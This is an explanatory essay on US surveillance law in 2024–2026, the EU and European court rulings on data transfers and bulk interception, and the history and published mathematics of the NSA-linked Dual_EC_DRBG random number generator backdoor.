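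The Act also expanded surveillance by adding the drug trade to the permitted subjects and calling for checks on foreigners travelling to the United States. Most controversially, it widened the range of companies that must help. The FISA Court had ruled that one unnamed company did not fall within the old definition, but Congress wrote a new one that reached far beyond that case. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the intelligence committee, promised to narrow it later, but the attempt failed. The government told PCLOB that it was applying the new definition only as it had promised Congress, which limits current practice but leaves the broader power in the law.

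FBI searches for Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Government auditors found that 98.5 per cent of the searches they reviewed for April to November 2024 followed the rules. But the FBI was also using a filter that let staff pick out the communications of particular people in contact with foreign targets, and it did not count these selections as searches. Justice Department overseers learned of the filter in August 2024. The FBI deactivated it after the department concluded that the selections were searches, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026).

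The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, considers the filter a systematic violation of the 2024 Act. PCLOB's staff thought the risk to privacy was probably minimal, since the results would mostly have overlapped with those of the original search. But the Act also required agents to justify looking for a particular American, and the filter let them skip that step. The filter also makes the 2024 figure too low. Even so, the fall from 2023 is large, and both the FISA Court and the Justice Department's inspector general found that compliance had improved.

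### A watchdog with one member

In January 2025 the Trump administration asked PCLOB's three Democratic members to resign. The chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, was already about to leave. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten refused, and the president removed them. This left only Beth Williams, a Republican, on a board that needs three members for a quorum. According to The Record, staff could continue approved projects, but the Board could not open new ones.

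LeBlanc and Felten sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, who had supervised the phone records programme on the FISA Court in 2009, ruled that their removal was illegal. In July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended their reinstatement, reasoning that the public suffers when a court wrongly shields executive officials from the president's oversight. The Supreme Court made their position much weaker on 29 June 2026, when it ruled six to three in another case, Trump v. Slaughter, that the president may remove members of independent agencies at will (Troutman Energy Report, *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies*, 2026).

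PCLOB's report of 2 April 2026 was therefore a staff report that no full board had voted on. It concluded that the country was safer with Section 702 and noted that 63 per cent of articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 drew on it. It also warned that FBI staff might now be searching the data for Americans too rarely, for fear of being punished for a mistake. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called it a "BethCLOB report". *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), in The Volokh Conspiracy, was more favourable and argued that the report left little doubt that the administration was carrying out the 2024 reforms in good faith.

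The critics' complaint does not disprove the report's figures, many of which come from court-supervised audits. But readers cannot see the classified evidence behind the report's judgements. In 2014 the agreement of five members from both parties, including two who had dissented over the phone records, offered readers some assurance. In 2026 readers had only the word of the staff and one member.

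### The votes of 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Overnight on 16–17 April, Republican leaders in the House lost votes on a five-year renewal and on an 18-month renewal that President Trump had demanded. The House then approved an extension to 30 April, and the Senate agreed by voice vote (Michigan Public, 2026). On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191 (Peller and Pecorin, 2026, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*). The Senate rejected it, partly because House Republicans had attached an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency. On 30 April both chambers passed another short extension, to 12 June, with a House vote of 261 to 111.

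Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden supported that extension in return for an agreement by the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee to ask the administration to publish a secret FISA Court opinion within 15 days. The opinion, issued on 17 March, approved the programme for another year but, by Wyden's account, also found major compliance problems. The administration did not publish it. In a letter to colleagues on 3 June, Wyden (2026) wrote that the opinion described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights, and he invited them to read a classified summary in a secure room. The public could not check his description of the opinion, just as it could not check what he said about Section 215 in 2011. The administration was asking Congress to renew the law without letting voters see what the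 court had found.

The programme then lost many of its Democratic supporters over Trump's choice of an acting director of national intelligence. On 2 June he picked Bill Pulte, a housing finance official with no intelligence background who had referred some of the president's perceived enemies to prosecutors over alleged mortgage fraud. Warner had been close to agreeing on a three-year renewal. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, with seven Republicans joining nearly all the Democrats, as Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026) reported. Six days later the House rejected a short extension by 218 to 198. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee and a strong supporter of Section 702, compared giving Pulte access to its data to putting a machine gun in a small child's hands, according to Roll Call's *House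 vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

The lapse was therefore only partly a victory for critics of surveillance. Some members voted no because they wanted a warrant requirement. Others approved of the power but voted no because they did not trust the person about to use it. This second group was questioning legitimacy more than legality or effectiveness, since neither the rules nor the value of the intelligence had changed that week.

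Collection continued after 12 June. Himes and others doubted whether companies would have to keep cooperating and would still be protected from lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) points to transition rules that keep existing orders and directives in force until they expire and preserve the companies' protection. In 2008, after the temporary law of 2007 expired, the FISA Court held that similar language let it keep enforcing directives issued under that law. Himes said nobody had tested the question in court, which was true of the 2026 lapse, but the 2008 ruling gave the government a good argument. Once the current approval ends, the government will generally need a separate order for each target, based on probable cause.

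Congress had still not renewed Section 702 by 20 November 2026, when *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that collection must end on 17 March 2027. Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections, and Himes wanted a renewal before the new members arrived because he expected them to insist on a very different law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill. Wyden opposed any renewal without major reforms and said he had never felt so close to winning them.

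### Two transfer agreements struck down in Europe

The debate in the United States was almost entirely about Americans. Section 702 allowed the NSA to target Europeans, and they challenged it through the law on data exports. Under European Union law, companies may generally send personal data to another country only if it will be adequately protected there. From 2000, American companies could meet this condition by promising to follow the Safe Harbour principles, which the European Commission had approved.

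In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, cited the PRISM disclosures in a complaint to the Irish data protection regulator. He objected that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to a country where the NSA could read it. The regulator refused to investigate, and an Irish court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. On 6 October 2015, in Schrems I, the Court struck down the Commission's approval of Safe Harbour. It held that protection abroad must be "essentially equivalent" to protection in the EU. Safe Harbour had let American national security demands override its principles, and the Commission had not established that US law limited those demands or gave Europeans a remedy. The judges did not have to decide exactly how PRISM worked, so the mistaken reports of direct access did not undermine the ruling.

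The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016. The United States gave written assurances about its surveillance and appointed an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle complaints from Europeans. In Schrems II, on 16 July 2020, the Court struck down Privacy Shield as well, this time examining Section 702 directly. It found that the FISA Court reviewed the programme's general rules but did not decide whether each foreign target was proper, and that the law did not limit surveillance of foreigners to what was strictly necessary. It also found that Europeans could not enforce their rights in an American court and that the ombudsperson could not issue binding orders to the intelligence agencies.

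Companies could still use standard contracts approved by the Commission, but they had to make sure the data would be safe, and a contract between two companies cannot bind the NSA. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for continuing to transfer data under such contracts.

President Biden had tried to meet the Court's objections in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086. The order requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate and, according to PCLOB's 2026 report, lists twelve permitted aims and four prohibited ones. It also led to a Data Protection Review Court, whose judges come from outside the government and can issue binding decisions. A European who complains has a security-cleared advocate to argue the case but is not told whether the NSA collected anything. The Commission accepted these arrangements in July 2023 as the basis of the EU–US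 Data Privacy Framework.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the framework. He argued that the review court was not independent, because the executive had created it, and that the agencies could collect data in bulk without a judge's prior approval. On 3 September 2025 the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed his case. It noted that the executive could remove the review court's judges only for cause and could not interfere with their work. It also read Schrems II as requiring judicial review of bulk collection, but not necessarily in advance. Latombe appealed.

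The General Court assessed the framework as it stood when the Commission approved it in 2023. PCLOB then had a quorum, and the Commission relied on it to check how the agencies applied the new safeguards. The removals of January 2025 therefore could not decide the case, although they weaken the framework in practice. A president can also revoke an executive order without Congress's approval. The Commission must keep the framework under review and can suspend it, but Europeans depend on American institutions that the president can change.

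### Big Brother Watch and the British law

After Snowden revealed that GCHQ was intercepting traffic in bulk from undersea cables, the British campaign group Big Brother Watch and other organizations and individuals sued in the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU court. On 25 May 2021 the Court's Grand Chamber ruled in Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom that the old British interception system had violated the rights to privacy and free expression.

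The judges allowed bulk interception, accepting that a state may need it to find unknown threats, but required safeguards at every stage, from the first capture of traffic to the use of an analyst's findings. The British system had three main defects. A minister, rather than an independent body, approved the warrants, the applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and analysts could use terms linked to a particular person without prior internal approval. By 12 votes to five, the Court found no violation in the way Britain received intelligence from foreign agencies, including material from PRISM. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque wrote in a separate opinion that the Court had "opened the gates" to an electronic Big Brother in Europe.

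By then Parliament had already replaced much of the system. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 expressly authorized bulk interception, bulk collection of communications data, large-scale hacking abroad, and the use of large databases about people, most of whom were of no interest to the agencies. Ministers still issue the warrants, but a judicial commissioner must normally approve them first, an arrangement called the double lock. The Act also lets the government require internet companies to keep, for up to a year, records of the services their customers connect to.

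### Did reform legalize what Snowden exposed?

Snowden thought the British Act had done that. He wrote in November 2016 that the United Kingdom had "just legalized the most extreme surveillance in the history of western democracy". A February 2015 ruling by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the British agencies, supports part of his criticism. The tribunal found that GCHQ's rules for receiving PRISM and upstream material from the NSA had been unlawful because the public did not know about them. It held that the arrangement had become lawful once the government disclosed the rules during the case, so GCHQ did not have to stop receiving the material. Section 702 had similarly given a statutory basis to parts of the surveillance that Bush began in secret.

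The reply is that secrecy was itself a large part of the wrong. David Anderson, a lawyer who reviewed Britain's surveillance laws in 2015, recommended that the government admit to the powers it used, set them out in clear law and have judges approve the warrants. The American record gives this argument some support, because Congress did not simply approve whatever the agencies were already doing. After both NSA programmes became public, it ended the bulk collection of phone records, which had produced little, and kept Section 702, which PCLOB had found valuable. Public scrutiny also contributed to new limits on FBI searches.

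Public rules do not ensure that an agency follows them. In 2023 the same British tribunal ruled that MI5, the domestic security service, had kept data unlawfully for years while ministers approved warrants based on its inaccurate assurances. Judicial commissioners, unaware of the problem, had also approved some of those warrants. Anderson's remedy therefore needs inspectors who can discover such failures and are free to report them. On this point the United States was worse off in 2026 than in 2014. Its surveillance law was public, but the FISA Court's latest opinion on compliance was secret, and the board that might have explained it to the public had only one member.

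## The back door in the Dual_EC_DRBG random number standard

The laws and rulings on Section 215 and Section 702 dealt with what the NSA may collect, not with its work to weaken encryption. The best-documented case of that work is Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), a random number generator that the NSA supplied and NIST standardized in 2006. The standard contains two constants, and whoever chose them could have kept a secret number that would let them predict the generator's output. Much of what outsiders know about the standard's history comes from emails and drafts that NIST released after freedom of information requests.

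### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

When a browser opens a secure connection to a bank, the two computers agree on a secret key and use it to encrypt everything they send. An eavesdropper who can guess the key can read the messages however strong the encryption is, so the key has to be unpredictable. A computer can gather only a little true randomness from its hardware, so it uses that randomness as the secret starting value for a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that turns a short starting value into a long stream of numbers that look random.

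The generator keeps an internal number called its state. Each time a program requests random numbers, the generator computes an output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. Every step follows a fixed rule, so anyone who learns the state can compute all later outputs.

Some of those outputs are public. TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, sends several random numbers unencrypted at the start of each connection, and the same generator may then produce the secret from which the two computers derive their key. An eavesdropper must therefore not be able to work back from a public number to the generator's state. With Dual EC, working back was impractical except for someone who knew one particular number.

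### The algorithm and the secret number

An elliptic curve is a set of points whose coordinates satisfy an equation such as *y² = x³ + ax + b*, with all arithmetic done modulo a prime number. Two points can be added to get a third, and adding *s* copies of a point *Q* gives the multiple *sQ*. A computer can find *sQ* quickly even if *s* is hundreds of bits long, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *s* from *Q* and *sQ* on a well-chosen curve. Many encryption and signature methods rely on the difficulty of this task, called the discrete logarithm problem.

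Dual EC uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, which are printed in the standard. Kelsey, in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, a set of slides from December 2013, describes what happens when the generator is in state *s*:

- It computes *sQ*, takes the x-coordinate, drops some of the bits and outputs the rest.
- It computes *sP* and takes the x-coordinate as its new state.

In short, it outputs most of *x(sQ)* and moves to state *x(sP)*. (Some versions change the state first, which makes no difference to the basic attack.) An eavesdropper who reconstructs *sQ* still cannot find *s*. But suppose she knows a number *d* such that *P = dQ*. She can multiply the point she has by *d*:

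*d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP*

The x-coordinate of the result is the generator's next state. She has skipped the hard problem, because she never needed *s*.

Finding *d* from *P* and *Q* would mean solving a discrete logarithm, but whoever creates the points can easily know *d* by picking it first and computing one point from the other. Nobody else can tell from the points alone whether this has happened.

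The dropped bits give little protection. In the most common version, an x-coordinate has 256 bits, and the generator drops 16 of them and outputs the other 240, or 30 bytes. The attacker has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible x-coordinates to try. About half belong to no point on the curve. Each of the others belongs to two points, *(x, y)* and *(x, −y)*, but multiplying either by *d* leads to the same state, so she needs to test only one. That leaves about 32,768 candidates. For each one, she computes the next output and compares it with what the generator produced. A demonstration program by Aris Adamantiadis did this in about 18.5 seconds on one processor core. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues cut the time to 3.7 seconds in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014).

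### A worked example on a small curve

The curve *y² = x³ + 2x + 2* modulo 17 is small enough to follow by hand. It has 18 ordinary points and one extra point that acts as zero, so the multiples of *Q* = (5, 1) repeat after 19 steps. The first nine are:

| Q | 2Q | 3Q | 4Q | 5Q | 6Q | 7Q | 8Q | 9Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | (6, 3) | (10, 6) | (3, 1) | (9, 16) | (16, 13) | (0, 6) | (13, 7) | (7, 6) |

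The next nine have the same x-coordinates in reverse order.

The designer secretly picks *d* = 5 and publishes *Q* = (5, 1) and *P* = 5*Q* = (9, 16). A user's generator is in the secret state *s* = 4. It outputs the x-coordinate of 4*Q*, which is 3, and the example is kept short by not dropping any bits. To get its new state, the generator computes 4*P* = 20*Q*. The multiples of *Q* repeat after 19, so 20*Q* is *Q* itself, and the new state is its x-coordinate, 5.

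The attacker sees only the output, 3. She puts *x* = 3 into the equation and gets 27 + 6 + 2 = 35, which is 1 modulo 17, so *y* must be 1 or 16. She takes the point (3, 1), multiplies it by 5 and gets (5, 1). The generator's new state is the x-coordinate, 5. If she had picked (3, 16) instead, she would have reached (5, 16) and the same state. She can now compute the next output, the x-coordinate of 5*Q*, which is 9, before the user's computer produces it. She can predict later outputs in the same way until the generator receives fresh randomness.

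On this curve anyone could find *d* by trying 18 values. On the curve in the standard there are about 10⁷⁷ values to try.

### How the NSA's constants entered the standards

An American National Standards Institute (ANSI) committee that writes standards for American banks began work on random number generators in 1998. It made little progress until 2003, when Kelsey joined on behalf of NIST and the NSA's design entered the draft. From then on, federal employees did most of the work. NIST began its own version in parallel, with nearly the same text and the same authors. Kelsey (2015) recalled in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that NIST contributed two of the four generators in its standard and the NSA contributed the other two.

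Few outsiders were in a position to object. ANSI charged for its standards, which discouraged academics from reading them. NIST's documents at the time did not identify the NSA as the source of Dual EC, and its standard listed only two NIST employees as authors.

Dual EC was an odd technical choice. The other three generators used hash functions and ciphers, which are fast. Dual EC was up to a thousand times slower, according to *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). However, there was a respectable academic tradition of generators with security proofs based on number theory, so it made some sense to consider one. Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop in July 2004 and claimed that it offered "increased assurance" in return for its slowness.

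That October Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that *P* was the curve's usual base point and that *Q* was "in essence" the public key for some random private key. He added that a public procedure could have produced *Q* instead, but the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

If Johnson was right, someone had picked a secret number *e* and computed *Q = eP*. Anyone who knows *e* can find *d* almost immediately, since *d* is the inverse of *e* (in the small example *e* is 4, because 4 × 5 = 20, which is 1 modulo 19). The procedure that the NSA rejected would have avoided this. A designer can feed a published phrase into a hash function, which scrambles it irreversibly, and use the result as the x-coordinate of *Q*. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and even the person who picked the phrase has no practical way to find *d*.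 Kelsey said in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why Johnson's answer mattered.

The United States had meanwhile put Dual EC into an international standard. Bernstein and colleagues reconstructed the episode from committee papers. In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was well into drafting a standard for random number generators that did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 voting countries approved the draft. Only the American delegation objected to the whole document, complaining that it lacked depth. It attached a 153-page replacement, based on the ANSI draft, that included Dual EC and the NSA's points. ISO published a standard that included Dual EC in 2005, a year before NIST did. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that the NSA had written the standard and pushed it on the international group, and had privately called the effort "a challenge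 in finesse".

### The warnings before publication

Several people noticed the problem while the standards were still drafts. Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian company that held patents on elliptic curve cryptography, had worked out the attack by January 2005. They applied for a patent covering ways to use the back door, for example to let police read encrypted traffic, and ways to close it. Brown later said he had wanted the possibility on the public record, "at first quietly". The application became public in July 2006, but almost nobody outside the company noticed it until late 2013.

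Niels Ferguson, a cryptographer at Microsoft, reported the same attack to the ANSI group in 2005, according to Kelsey. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". It wanted devices that already used those points to qualify for government certification, and thought it reasonable to let other users generate their own.

According to Kelsey's 2013 slides, the back door "didn't seem like a real threat" to the group. The obvious solution was to replace *P* and *Q* with points that anyone could verify, but at least one manufacturer had already built a product around the NSA's points, so the group kept them and added an optional method for making new ones.

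The option to use different points had little practical value. Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* (2014) pointed out that the standard advised users to keep the original points "to avoid using potentially weak points". The standard also required those points in any product certified under FIPS 140-2, the federal test for encryption products. A company that wanted to sell to the government could therefore avoid the NSA's constants only by giving up certification. As far as Kelsey knew, nobody ever used different points.

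In March 2006 the Norwegian mathematician Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper on a different flaw, a slight bias in Dual EC's output. The generator drops so few bits that some 30-byte strings correspond to more points on the curve than others, so they come up a little more often. Gjøsteen conceded that the practical effect was modest. But he found it hard to see how such flaws would be acceptable in a generator built from ciphers or hash functions, and he wrote that NIST should not accept them in one based on number theory either. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, in Eindhoven, improved his attack and called the generator insecure.

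Dropping many more bits would have removed the bias and also closed the back door, although nobody made that connection publicly at the time. An attacker can try 2¹⁶ candidates in seconds, but if the generator dropped half of the 256 bits, she would have to try 2¹²⁸, which no computer can do. According to Edward Felten, the Princeton computer scientist who later served on PCLOB, the NSA told NIST that the bias needed no correction, and NIST accepted this. Felten was one of seven experts who reviewed the affair for a 2014 report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*.

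Both papers reached NIST after its 1 February 2006 deadline for comments, but this is a weak excuse for publishing the standard in June with the bias uncorrected. NIST acted on other late comments and was still editing the text in May.

NIST revised the standard in March 2007, which made Dual EC easier to exploit. The standard let programs mix extra input, such as the time of day, into the state *s*. In the 2006 version, this often prevented the attack. The attacker could still compute *sP*, but because the extra input had altered *s* before the next step, she could not derive the next state from *sP*, even if she guessed the input correctly. The revised version updated the state once more at the end of each request. This let her recover the updated state, so she only had to guess the extra input.

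NIST said it made the change to protect past outputs if someone stole the current state. Bernstein and colleagues replied that a simpler and faster change would have given full protection without repairing the back door. That makes the revision suspicious, but committees sometimes choose clumsy solutions, and none of the attacks researchers later carried out on real software depended on the revision.

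### Shumow and Ferguson's warning and NIST's decision

In August 2007 Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow described the attack in a short talk at Crypto, the field's main annual conference. They explained that whoever had generated *P* and *Q* could predict the generator's later output from a small sample. A sample of 32 bytes was enough in all their experiments with the 256-bit curve. They recommended varying the points and shortening the outputs. They also stressed that they were not accusing NIST of intentionally inserting a back door.

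Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, brought the warning to a wider public in Wired that November and advised readers not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST replied to him that it would not withdraw the algorithm because it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers.

Requiring evidence of a back door put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Whoever generated *Q* could keep the number needed to exploit a back door without leaving any evidence, so NIST should have expected to find none whether or not the back door was real. NIST staff came to the same conclusion, telling the 2014 reviewers that they had asked whether they thought there was a back door when the question should have been, "Should we include an algorithm in our standards that could have a trapdoor?"

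NIST's staff told the reviewers that they had left the algorithm mostly unchanged because the Defense Department already used it and they thought a back door unlikely. They had some reason to trust the NSA. Felten noted that the agency had strengthened the Data Encryption Standard of the 1970s by changing part of its design, and had later corrected a flaw in a widely used hash function. But the agency had also argued for a shorter key in the Data Encryption Standard, which made the cipher easier to break. Felten knew of no technical justification for the shorter key. He concluded that NIST had acted in good faith but had deferred to the NSA instead of using its own judgement.

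Most academic cryptographers thought the talk and Schneier's article had put an end to Dual EC. In 2013 they discovered that more than 50 certified products contained it. NIST advised against using it that September and removed it in 2015, as part of reforms to its standards process.

### The RSA deal

Dual EC was so slow that few programmers would have chosen it. But many used BSAFE, an encryption software library from RSA Security, which used Dual EC unless they changed the setting. In a post republished with *The strange story of "Extended Random"*, the Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green dates this default to 2004, before ISO or NIST had finished their standards.

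In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the preferred method in BSAFE. RSA had told customers in September to stop using the generator. It disputed the suggestion that it had taken money for a back door, although Green found its denial hard to interpret. In February 2014 its chairman, Art Coviello, gave a fuller explanation at the company's annual conference. He said that RSA's market for encryption tools had increasingly narrowed to the federal government and its suppliers, and that making Dual EC the default allowed the company to meet certification requirements.

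Coviello's explanation accounts for why RSA included Dual EC, but not why RSA made it the default. NIST's standard had three other generators, all faster, and a customer who needed Dual EC could have switched it on. Green made this point about RSA's choice in general, adding that BSAFE was meant partly for small devices, where speed matters. RSA also made its decision in 2004, and the standard dates from 2006, so certification cannot fully explain the decision, though RSA may have been preparing for the standard.

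None of this establishes that RSA knew about the back door. RSA had a seat on the ANSI committee, where some members understood the danger by 2005, but Green could not tell how widely they had shared that knowledge. The company may simply have done a favour for its most important customer and trusted that an algorithm on its way to becoming a federal standard was safe. NIST's approval made the NSA's request look like routine government business, whereas a request to use an unknown algorithm would have looked suspicious.

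### Attacks on real software

Shumow and Ferguson's attack assumed the eavesdropper could see enough consecutive output. Real TLS connections reveal only a few random bytes, in an order that depends on the software. Checkoway, Green, Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and others tested whether the back door would work in practice against four libraries: the C and Java versions of BSAFE, Microsoft's SChannel, which is part of Windows, and OpenSSL, which many web servers use.

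The researchers did not know the NSA's *d*, if it existed, so they picked their own at random, computed a new *Q* from it and put this into each library in place of the official one. For BSAFE and SChannel, whose source code was not public, they first had to work out from the compiled programs where the constants were and how to bypass the checks that protected them. Then they recorded connections and tried to decrypt them as a passive eavesdropper would, using a cluster of 16 processors. The table gives the longest time each attack could take.

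| Library and situation | What the attacker had to guess | Time |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 16 bits, and where an output block began | 2.4 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | 32 bits | 64 minutes |
| SChannel, with earlier connections recorded | 32 bits | 63 minutes |
| SChannel, with one connection only | about 34 bits | 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL after repair, with process number and counter known | 16 bits, and the time in microseconds | 1.2 seconds |
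| OpenSSL after repair, with only the counter known | the same, and the process number | 83 minutes |

The differences came from small programming decisions that seemed unrelated to security. At the start of a connection, a TLS server sends a session identifier of up to 32 bytes and a further 28 random bytes. BSAFE for C saved unused random bytes for the next request, so the two public numbers together contained a complete 30-byte output and part of another, which the attacker could use to check her guess. BSAFE for Java did not generate its identifier separately, so she had only the 28 bytes and had to guess another 16 bits. SChannel generated its secret key before the 28 public bytes, so she had to start from an earlier connection or from the identifier, part of which SChannel had altered. SChannel also omitted, apparently by mistake, the step that NIST had added in 2007, but this did not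 stop the attack.

OpenSSL was the exception. A self-test bug in its certified version shut the generator down whenever a program tried to use Dual EC, which blocked the attack completely. The bug suggests that nobody had ever used Dual EC in the public version, since anyone who tried would have noticed the failure. The researchers fixed the bug because a company might have done so privately. The repaired version mixed the time, a counter and the program's process number into each request. If an attacker did not know the counter either, each unknown bit of it doubled the attack time of 83 minutes, and the attack could become impractical.

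An intelligence agency could easily afford to attack the other libraries. The researchers estimated that the electricity for a typical attack would cost between a thousandth of a cent and a dollar, and that about 100,000 processors could break a BSAFE or SChannel connection in less than a second. An agency could also record traffic and decrypt it years later. If the server used certain kinds of digital signature, breaking a single connection would reveal its long-term signing key and let the attacker impersonate the server.

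Estimating how many people were exposed is much harder. The researchers scanned the public internet and got usable replies from 21.8 million web servers. Only 720 had the mark of BSAFE for Java. About 2.7 million appeared to run SChannel, but SChannel used Dual EC only if an administrator selected it. The scan could not reliably detect BSAFE for C, whose mark was off by default, and it did not cover devices on private networks. So Dual EC was probably rare on public websites by 2014, but the scan is poor evidence about its use in other equipment or in earlier years.

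### Extended Random

An eavesdropper who held *d* would have benefited if TLS revealed a few more random bytes. Between 2006 and 2010 several people, including NSA employees, proposed four additions to TLS that would have had this effect. The best known is Extended Random, which Margaret Salter of the NSA and the consultant Eric Rescorla proposed in 2008 at the Defense Department's request. It lets each computer send a longer public random number, so the attacker sees a complete output. For the most common version of Dual EC, this reduces the number of candidate points from about two billion to about 32,000.

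Extended Random does no harm when the random numbers come from a sound generator. Salter and Rescorla wrote in their draft that the Defense Department wanted it so that the public numbers would be at least twice as long as the security level, for "cryptographic parity". Bernstein and colleagues replied that cryptographers do not commonly use this phrase and that no known attack comes close to exploiting the shorter numbers. Green believed the NSA had not told Rescorla its motives.

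The body that maintains TLS adopted none of the four proposals. But Checkoway and colleagues found the code for Extended Random in BSAFE for Java, switched off. They had no evidence that RSA had sold a version with it switched on. If RSA had done so only for government customers, this would have counted against the back-door theory because, as Green remarked, the government had little reason to spy on itself.

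A fault in some old Canon printers later showed that RSA's commercial customers had received Extended Random and put active copies into ordinary office equipment. The printers' web pages stopped working with browsers that used a new version of TLS, and David Benjamin traced the fault to BSAFE. The printers' software identified Extended Random by a number that the new version of TLS used for something else. Green did not think the NSA had been interested in printers. He thought they had outlived whatever other products contained the same software.

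### What is documented and what is inferred

Part of the case against the NSA no longer depends on Snowden's disclosures. NIST has confirmed that the NSA supplied Dual EC. The mathematics shows that whoever generated *Q* could have kept *d*, and the tests on TLS show how useful *d* would have been. The NSA knew about the possibility of a back door before NIST published the standard, since it responded when members of the ANSI group raised it in 2005.

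The leaked memos are less conclusive than many later accounts suggest. The New York Times reported in September 2013 that they "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) note that this article described the standard without naming it, and that the newspaper identified it as Dual EC a few days later. The SIGINT Enabling budget pages mention no particular standard. The public therefore has to rely partly on the reporters' account of documents it has not seen.

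No public document shows that the NSA kept *d* or used it to read anyone's messages, so both claims are inferences. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door, and Kostyuk and Landau see "strong reason to believe" that the agency knew the relation between the two points.

In an innocent version of the story, the NSA wanted a generator based on number theory for its own systems, produced *Q* by the quickest method and destroyed the private key. It then resisted changes because the Defense Department had already bought equipment. The proposals for longer public numbers came from officials who liked wide safety margins, and the payment to RSA helped a government customer get the product it wanted. The many obstacles to exploiting Dual EC fit this version, since an agency with full control over the process would be unlikely to leave OpenSSL's implementation broken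 or let all four additions to TLS fail.

But the innocent explanation is hard to reconcile with Johnson's email. An agency with nothing to hide might have refused to change *Q*, but it is hard to see why it would have forbidden him to discuss how to generate a verifiable one. The innocent explanation also doesn't account for why the NSA needed RSA's other customers to use Dual EC by default. Green admits that a person looking for a back door never gets absolute proof and has to judge how many coincidences to accept. Here almost every decision attributed to the NSA would help anyone who held *d*, and the agency had a funded programme to influence standards for that purpose. The inference that it kept *d* is therefore strong, but there is much less evidence that it used *d* successfully.

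Felten said that the suspected back doors in NIST's standards also made users less secure against criminals and foreign spies. A defender who accepts the inference might answer that a back door that only the NSA can open does not expose Americans to anyone else. Felten called such a back door a "pure trapdoor" and thought it might be worth debating. In Dual EC, an outsider without *d* still faces a discrete logarithm, but *d* is a single short number that someone could steal or leak. An intruder who can change *Q* in a product can also install his own back door, as happened in firewalls made by Juniper.

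### The NSA's explanation

Richard George, technical director of the NSA's defensive branch until 2011, said at a security conference in May 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use, had expected its slowness to put everyone else off and had told NIST that others could use any constants they liked. He did not mention the certification rule that required the NSA's constants, or the payment that made Dual EC the default for RSA's customers. He also said that he had challenged critics to generate their own constants and recover real data, and that nobody had done it, although Checkoway and colleagues had released a paper doing so the month before.

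The best-known statement came from Michael Wertheimer in the February 2015 issue of the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, which listed him as the NSA's director of research. *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II* reports that, according to an NSA spokesperson, he had retired the previous autumn and submitted the article afterwards. Wertheimer called the agency's failure to drop its support for Dual EC "regrettable". He wrote that the NSA should have dropped it as soon as researchers discovered the potential for a back door, and that the cost of replacing the algorithm in the Defense Department was not a good enough reason to continue. He also wrote that the affair cast suspicion on the NSA's other work on standards.

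Critics noted that this conceded little. Woit (2015), in *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*, wrote that Wertheimer seemed at first glance to claim that the NSA had not known about the possible back door. Green pointed out that Wertheimer regretted only the continued support for Dual EC after the warnings, not the decision to put it into the standards.

Green also answered Wertheimer's defence point by point. Wertheimer had written that Dual EC was only one of four generators and that nobody had to use it. This was true of the standard, but RSA had made Dual EC the default in BSAFE, reportedly for money. Wertheimer had also written that only certain Defense Department applications had to use the NSA's points. Green replied that the original proposal had offered no alternative, that the standard kept recommending those points after the warnings, and that NIST had left the method for generating new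 ones in an ANSI document that users had to buy. Wertheimer's third point was that researchers had openly studied the danger in 2007. By then, members of the ANSI committee had known about it for at least two years, and RSA had been distributing the generator for three.

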